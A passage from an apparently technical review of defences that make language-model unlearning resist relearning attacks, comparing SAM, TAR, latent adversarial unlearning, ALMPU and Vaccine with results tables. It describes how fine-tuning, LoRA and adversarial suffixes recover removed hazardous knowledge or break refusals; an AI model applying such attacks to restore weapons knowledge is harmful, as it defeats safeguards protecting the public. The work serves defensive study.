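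Pruning can also reduce a model's general performance. Pruning a 14-billion-weight Qwen model lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, but also lowered its MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%. After fine-tuning on retain data, the pruned model's cybersecurity accuracy was 41.7%, while the accuracy of an RMU version rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. But the test didn't include an attacker with forget data.

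None of the methods in the main comparison used SAM, so FRAG can't show whether SAM's benefit comes from changing better-placed weights. A direct test would measure FRAG and curvature along the unlearning update for the same models, with and without SAM.

### Sharpening the forget loss on purpose

If a flat forget loss protects a model, making that loss sharper should make relearning easier. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna, ICLR 2026) comes close to testing this with image classifiers.

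Its theory treats each image as a set of patches. One patch contains a signal φ that identifies the class, and the others contain random noise. A small network can classify its training images correctly by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each image. Each filter in the network responds only to patches that match its weights well enough, and training adjusts the filter using only those patches.

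Earlier work showed that SAM reduces the memorising of noise. Its weight perturbation makes the image harder to classify, which switches off filters that respond to the image's noise, so training doesn't strengthen them. For forget images, the unlearning objective gets worse when the model classifies them correctly, so the perturbation instead makes these filters respond more strongly, and they stay on. Tang and Khanna prove that, in their model, SAM therefore fits the noise in forget images about as much as ordinary training does, while still suppressing it in retain images.

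They also prove that SAM learns the retain signal faster, by a factor proportional to ‖φ‖², so it can preserve retained ability with a smaller retain weight. When they lowered this weight in their experiments, the classifiers trained and unlearned without SAM collapsed first. SAM could therefore help unlearning by allowing stronger forgetting, regardless of its effect on the shape of the forget loss. However, their SAM perturbs the retain and forget losses together, unlike the min-max objective, and their theorems concern accuracy on new images, not relearning.

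The finding about forget images suggested a method that overfits to them deliberately, Sharp MinMax. It picks out the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set, 30% of the network for the CIFAR-100 images. It trains the remaining weights on the retain set with SAM, and the selected ones with the sign of SAM's sharpness term reversed:

min over θ_F of ℓ_f(θ_F) − [ max over δ of ℓ_f(θ_F + δ) − ℓ_f(θ_F) ]

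This rewards weights where a small change undoes a lot of forgetting. The table gives the average rise in accuracy on forgotten images, in percentage points, after one pass of retraining on the forget set at three learning rates.

| Unlearning method | Rate 0.002 | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 8.6 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| GradDiff with adaptive SAM | 8.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Split weights, no SAM or sharpening | 13.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |
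| Split weights, SAM on retain part, sharpening on forget part | 8.3 | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The deliberately sharpened classifier relearned slightly less than the one unlearned with adaptive SAM throughout, so a flat forget loss does not seem necessary for resisting this attack.

The result is suggestive but not conclusive, partly because the attack was short, at one pass over the data. The last row of the table also adds both SAM on the retain part and sharpening on the forget part to the row above it, and either could explain the lower recovery. It is also unclear whether the method produced a sharp model overall, because when Tang and Khanna plotted the loss around the hardest forget images, the split model was flatter with the SAM and sharpening steps than without them.

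*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* also reports a case where flatness went with easier relearning. Training the original classifier with adaptive SAM, before any unlearning, led to higher recovery in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 2.4 points. Perhaps a flat original minimum lets an attacker regain accuracy without getting as close to the original weights. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which would mean that a flat loss helps the attacker around the original weights but helps the defender around the unlearned ones.

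### Low-loss paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, studied flatness over much longer distances. Two trained networks are mode-connected if some path between their weights never raises the loss sharply. Cheng and Amiri extend this to unlearning by requiring the ordinary loss to stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set along the whole path. They call this mode connectivity in unlearning (MCU), which is unrelated to Minor Component Unlearning, also abbreviated MCU.

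Between unlearned models θ₁ and θ₂, they train a third set of weights θ₁₂ to bend the path:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

Smooth paths were common, for instance between NPO models trained with different random seeds on MUSE, but some joined models that had unlearned badly. The paths became smoother as the forget set and the model grew, while unlearning got worse. Along one path between RMU models, the scores for memorised text and retained knowledge barely changed, yet the privacy-leakage score swung between −100 and +100. A smooth path is therefore not enough to show that the models on it have forgotten well or keep the data private.

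Cheng and Amiri found that averaging models along a path helped against relearning. They averaged the weights of two NPO models and three evenly spaced models on a path between them, then fine-tuned the result on general Wikipedia text. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the averaged model kept much more of its unlearning than a standard NPO model. They attribute this to a smoother loss.

Smoothness is only one possible reason. Finding the path requires further training on the unlearning objective, so the averaged model also benefits from more unlearning. Training on Wikipedia text is also a weak attack compared with RTT, which trains on facts from the forgotten subject. Fan and colleagues had already found that averaging the weights from a single training run helps. Comparing the two kinds of averaging at equal training time and utility would show whether averaging along the path helps more.

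A path is smooth only along one curve, and an attacker can leave it in any direction. The straight line from the original model to the unlearned one is more relevant to relearning. Cheng and Amiri found that a model moving along this line often behaves much like the original for most of the way and forgets strongly only after it passes a threshold. It first stops reproducing text word for word and later loses the underlying knowledge. If the threshold is close to the unlearned weights, an attacker can recover the knowledge by reversing only the last part of the change. A defender would then need to push the model well past the threshold, and a flat loss in a small ball around the unlearned weights doesn't guarantee that the model is that far past it.

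## What other attackers can unlearning be trained against?

SAM's simulated attacker takes one step of length ρ through the weights. A developer can keep the outer training and replace this attacker with a more capable one, such as a full fine-tuning run, or with one that takes less compute and changes the model's internal representations instead of its weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tested SAM alongside CIR and Minor Component Unlearning, which resist fine-tuning without simulating an attacker.

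### Fine-tuning attacks inside training

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) is the best-known defence that simulates real fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train on this objective:

min over θ of λ_TR × average over attacks A of ℓ_TR(A(θ)) + λ ℓ_r(θ)

A(θ) denotes the weights after attack A fine-tunes the model. The tamper-resistance loss ℓ_TR is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text, and λ_TR scales this loss. The objective has no radius, so an attack can move any weight any distance. The only limit is the attack's length, which is 64 fine-tuning steps in these experiments. The objective also averages over a sample of attacks, whereas the min-max objective takes the worst case.

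Tamirisa and colleagues start from a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Sample one or more attacks and run each for 64 steps from the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of ℓ_TR at the attacked weights.
3. Compute the retain gradient at the original weights.
4. Update the original weights with the weighted sum of the two gradients.

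TAR follows SAM's algorithm but replaces the single step with a fine-tuning run. Like SAM, it ignores how the attacker's updates would differ if the starting weights changed. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, which is usually used to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, whereas TAR is used to find starting weights that make the model slow to learn one subject.

TAR's gradient assumes that moving the starting weights moves the attacker's end point by the same amount. This shortcut is less accurate for a long attack than for a single step. Suppose the attacker's loss is quadratic with curvature 1 and the learning rate is 0.05, so each step removes 5% of the remaining distance to the minimum. Moving the starting weights by one unit then moves the end point by 0.95 units after one step, but by only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 0.04 units, after 64 steps.

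Simulating a longer attack still changes the directions in which unlearning moves the weights. In the earlier bowl with curvatures of 10 and 1, ten attack steps reverse almost all of the change along the steep axis but only 40% along the flat one. If unlearning moved the weights equally far along both axes, GradDiff's gradient would be ten times as large along the steep axis at the unlearned weights, but about 60 times as large along the flat axis at the attacked weights. Training against the longer attack therefore moves the weights mainly in directions where recovery is slow, which training against a ball of radius 0.01 encourages only weakly.

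### Why TAR doesn't negate the attacker's loss

The result depended heavily on the choice of ℓ_TR. An earlier defence negated the attacker's loss, as Fan and colleagues' objective does. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low. The bowl example may explain this, because forgetting along its steep directions produces a large loss that an attacker can quickly remove.

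They replaced the negated loss with negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so training pushes the attacked model towards pure guessing on hazardous text. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens in the vocabulary, whereas the next-token loss can grow without limit. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed along its whole 64-step path.

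In TAR, the attacker's and defender's losses are no longer exact opposites, so training is a bi-level problem instead of a min-max one. TAR therefore lacks the min-max guarantee, which SAM's one-step search doesn't provide either.

### How well did TAR resist fine-tuning?

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, data and number of steps. The default attack ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as many as the attacks simulated during training. The table reports retained accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the forgotten one and forget accuracy on WMDP.

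| Accuracy, % | Retained, before attack | Forget, before attack | Forget, average after attack | Forget, after the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: original model | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | – |
| Biology: maximum entropy, no simulated attack | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 | 72 |
| Biology: RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 71 |
| Biology: TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 |
| Chemistry: original model | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 | – |
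| Chemistry: TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 |
| Cybersecurity: original model | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 | – |
| Cybersecurity: TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 |

TAR's averages are far better than those of any method without a simulated attacker. The most useful comparison is with the maximum-entropy method, which also raises entropy on the forget set but doesn't attack the model during training. Its biology accuracy returned to 65.8%, so the simulated attack probably accounts for much of TAR's resistance.

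TAR's resistance came with a large loss of utility. Retained accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, and in biology the model lost 30% of its margin over guessing. The other methods lost almost no utility, so they and TAR were not compared at equal utility. The loss alone is unlikely to explain TAR's resistance, though, since Deeb and Roger recovered most historical dates from an RMU model that had lost far more utility.

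For published weights, the last column matters more than the average, because an attacker can try many settings and keep the best. The strongest biology attack undid 94% of the unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues write that accuracy stayed near chance for nearly all attacks, but in biology this holds for only 18 of 26 attacks, and the other eight reached accuracies of 43% to 68%. TAR did better on the other two subjects, where the strongest attack undid about half of the unlearning.

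Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA, and to some learning rates outside the range used in training. They showed that a developer can patch particular weaknesses by training against them. They included some of the 26 test attacks because those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the final scores partly measure resistance to attacks that influenced its design.

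TAR helped less when the aim was to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR-trained model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Later tests and a successor

Whether a fine-tuning attack on TAR succeeds can also depend on the random initialisation. Tamirisa and colleagues average each attack's score over three runs, which can hide this variation. For example, one biology attack's score of 53% could come from two runs at 67% and one at 25%. An attacker needs only one success, and an attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

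In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) warn more generally that supposedly unlearned information often remains easy to recover. They also found that WMDP accuracy is sometimes unrelated to whether a model has lost particular kinds of weapons knowledge. This limits what TAR's unlearning results can show, because they all use WMDP accuracy. A model could fail the multiple-choice questions and still give useful answers in another format.

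Later work has kept the simulated attack and tried to reduce the damage to other abilities. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* confirms that meta-learning consistently improves resistance to attacks. It combines this with disruption masking, which changes a weight only if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign for that weight. At the start of the two-weight example, the forget gradient is (3, 0.4) and the retain gradient is (−0.7, 0.4), so disruption masking would freeze θ₁ and lower θ₂. That protects retained ability, but most of the forget loss would remain, because θ₁ accounts for 0.45 of the total 0.53. A large model has many more weights for which the two gradients have the same sign.

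A commenter on that progress report argued that defences of this kind are relatively weak against attacks they weren't trained on, and expected scrubbing the weights with random noise to work better when the attack is unknown. TAR's weakness against parameter-efficient fine-tuning is consistent with the first claim. By contrast, a norm ball includes weight changes in every direction and from any optimiser, but only very small ones.

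### How much more does TAR cost than SAM?

For each sampled attack, a TAR training step computes 64 gradients for the attack and one for ℓ_TR. The retain loss adds one more per step, so a step with one sampled attack takes 66 gradients. SAM takes three, so TAR does about 22 times as much work per step. With four sampled attacks the total is 261, or 87 times SAM's. Tamirisa and colleagues use a shortcut for sampling attacks that should lower these counts. TAR also has to store a second set of weights and the attacker's optimiser state during each attack.

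Shankar and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues with showing that NPO with SAM matches TAR at over 600 times the speed. The preprint by Fan and colleagues has no comparison with TAR and gives no running times, and the abstract of the published version mentions neither.

A 600-fold difference is arithmetically possible. TAR ran for 750 outer steps on WMDP, so by gradient count the SAM run would have to be about 28 steps long if TAR samples one attack per step, or about 110 if it samples four. Batch size, text length and hardware would change these numbers.

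The other half of the claim, that the two defences perform equally well, fits less well with the separate tests. A long relearning attack restored about 94% of the biology accuracy that NPO with SAM had removed, while TAR's average biology accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. The models, data and attacks differed, and TAR lost a lot of utility, so these results don't settle which defence is better. But the evidence that SAM takes less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it performs as well as TAR.

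### Attackers that change hidden states

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden states, the representations that pass from one layer to the next. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it to persistent harmful behaviours in language models in 2024. The general objective is

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ κ of L(θ, h + δ)

where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer, κ is the radius, and L is a loss that is high when the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The weights stay fixed during the inner search.

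*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to unlearning, to defend against adversarial prompts. Its method, latent adversarial unlearning (LAU), perturbs hidden states because any adversarial prompt must work by changing them, and searching over a continuous vector is much easier than searching over combinations of tokens. For each batch, LAU takes six gradient steps to find a perturbation at layer 4 that brings back the forget text, then trains the weights with that perturbation in place.

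An inner step takes less compute than an ordinary gradient because it needs no weight gradients and can skip the first four of 32 layers. If leaving out the weight gradients saves a third of the work, the six inner steps take about as much compute as 3.5 ordinary gradients. Adding the forget and retain gradients brings a training step to about 5.5, nearly twice as much as SAM but far less than TAR.

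Yuan and colleagues tested LAU on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world knowledge such as facts about J.K. Rowling. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output, both for the forgotten subject and for neighbouring subjects that the model should still know. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| RWKU score, % | Forgotten subject | Neighbouring subjects |
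|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO with LAU | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 46.3 | 76.5 |
| NPO with a retain loss and LAU | 21.4 | 70.5 |

Even without an attack, LAU made the models forget much more, though they also lost some neighbouring knowledge. The last row compares well with plain NPO, with a forget score 19 points lower and a neighbouring score less than 5 points lower. The benefit was smaller with gradient ascent, where the score on the forgotten subject fell from 68.4 to 57.2.

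Part of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the worst perturbation. Adding a small random vector with no inner steps improved forgetting, just as randomised smoothing of the weights gave some protection in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Too many inner steps made the result worse. Perturbing early layers worked best, but perturbing the input embeddings had no effect. Yuan and colleagues attribute this lack of effect to the perturbation altering the whole prompt instead of imitating an added suffix.

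Yuan and colleagues then attacked the models with optimised suffixes, which are strings of apparently meaningless tokens added to a question. The suffixes raised the forget score nearly twice as much without LAU as with it. They report no fine-tuning attack, so their results are not direct evidence about relearning.

### Why hidden-state resistance need not stop relearning

A small model shows how a defence can stop every hidden-state attack and still fail against fine-tuning. Suppose the model multiplies its input by a weight a to get a hidden state, then multiplies the hidden state by a weight b to get its answer. With an input of 1 and a = b = 1, the answer is 1. Unlearning can remove the answer by setting b to 0. No change to the hidden state can then bring it back, however large κ is, because the model multiplies the hidden state by zero. But the hidden state still holds the knowledge,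 so an attacker can restore the answer just by fine-tuning b back to 1.

Perturbing the weights exposes this problem. With a = 1 and b = 0, an attacker with a radius of 0.1 can raise the answer to about 0.1. If a is also 0, the same attacker can reach only 0.005. Min-max training on the weights therefore favors removing the knowledge from the hidden state, whereas the objective of hidden-state training is already met once b is 0.

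Hidden-state training covers some fine-tuning attacks. If an attacker changes only the layers below the perturbation and shifts the hidden state by no more than κ, the attack resembles those used in training. LAU perturbs layer 4, so an attacker who fine-tunes all of Llama-3-8B can also change the 28 layers above it. PRISM, from Yan and colleagues, perturbs the weights as well as the representations.

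### Targeting the parts that matter most

*A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) restricts the hidden-state attacker to selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Its method, adaptive localised memory perturbation unlearning (ALMPU), first finds the heads most involved in producing hazardous text. To do this, it freezes the model, attaches multipliers to each head's output, and trains them to make the forget text more likely. A penalty keeps most of the multipliers near zero, and the method selects the heads whose multipliers change most.

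ALMPU then alternates between two updates. One trains the weights with RMU's forget and retain losses. The other trains a perturbation δ, added to the selected heads' outputs, to restore the original model's predictions on forget text. A penalty on ‖δ‖², rather than a fixed radius, limits the perturbation's size. The two updates need about three gradients per step, similar to SAM, in addition to the initial search for heads.

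However, the published algorithm updates the weights using RMU's losses without the perturbation, so the simulated attack never affects them. Followed literally, it would train the same weights as RMU. The code may keep the perturbation in place during the weight update, but the paper says that this stage doesn't involve it. It is therefore unclear whether the mechanism that Tian and Zhou describe produced the measured benefit.

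That benefit was considerable against short attacks. They unlearned WMDP's biology from Zephyr-7B, whose original effectiveness is 35.4%, and fine-tuned on forget-set examples.

| Unlearning effectiveness, % | Before attack | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 70.0 | 52.5 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| RMU | 70.9 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 38.2 | 36.1 |
| ALMPU | 70.1 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 54.6 | 42.2 |

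After 10 examples, ALMPU kept 90% of its unlearning effect and RMU kept 46%. After 50, ALMPU kept only 20%. At 20 examples, ALMPU's advantage over RMU was 16 points. By comparison, SAM added 3 points to RMU in Fan and colleagues' test, though that test used a different attack. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU scores, so some of the resistance could come from general damage to the model.

ALMPU gave no advantage over RMU against fine-tuning on unrelated data, which RMU already resisted. After fine-tuning on 500 Wikipedia texts, effectiveness was 68.1% for ALMPU, 68.5% for RMU and 39.8% for NPO.

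Selecting which heads to perturb affected the initial unlearning more than resistance to the attack. When Tian and Zhou perturbed every head in the layer, effectiveness before the attack fell from 70.1% to 63.9%, but after an attack with 50 examples it was 43.1%, slightly higher than with selected heads. Selecting heads seems to avoid unnecessary interference with forgetting, and the perturbation itself may provide most of the protection, if the code applies it.

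Vaccine, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies perturbations earlier, while a developer is first teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. It adds a loss that makes the model's embeddings, its internal representations of text, less sensitive to change. This is meant to help refusals survive later fine-tuning. Vaccine has no forget set, so the hazardous knowledge stays in the model even if Vaccine works. Tamirisa and colleagues criticise a group of defences that includes Vaccine for having been tested against few attackers or showing limited robustness. Their comparisons confirmed this for two other methods in the group.

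### Realism against cost

TAR's attacker is the most realistic because it fine-tunes the model as a real attacker would, but without shortcuts each training step takes at least 20 times as much compute as SAM's. Hidden-state attackers take about one to two times as much compute as SAM, but they leave out most of the weight changes that relearning can make. Training against a more realistic attacker also limits the defence to attacks similar to those used in training. The results in the table come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

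| Defence | What the simulated attacker changes | Limit on the attacker | Estimated gradients per training step | Measured resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | weights, in one step | length ρ | 3 | with NPO, a quarter of the effect left after 60 texts |
| TAR | weights, by fine-tuning | 64 steps | 66 or more, before shortcuts | near chance after 18 of 26 biology attacks; the strongest undid 94% |
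| LAU | hidden state at layer 4, in six steps | length κ | about 5.5 | adversarial suffixes about half as effective; no fine-tuning test |
| ALMPU | outputs of selected attention heads | penalty on size | about 3, plus the search for heads | 90% of the effect left after 10 examples, 20% after 50 |
| Vaccine | embeddings, during refusal training | size of the perturbation | – | protects refusals, not forgetting |
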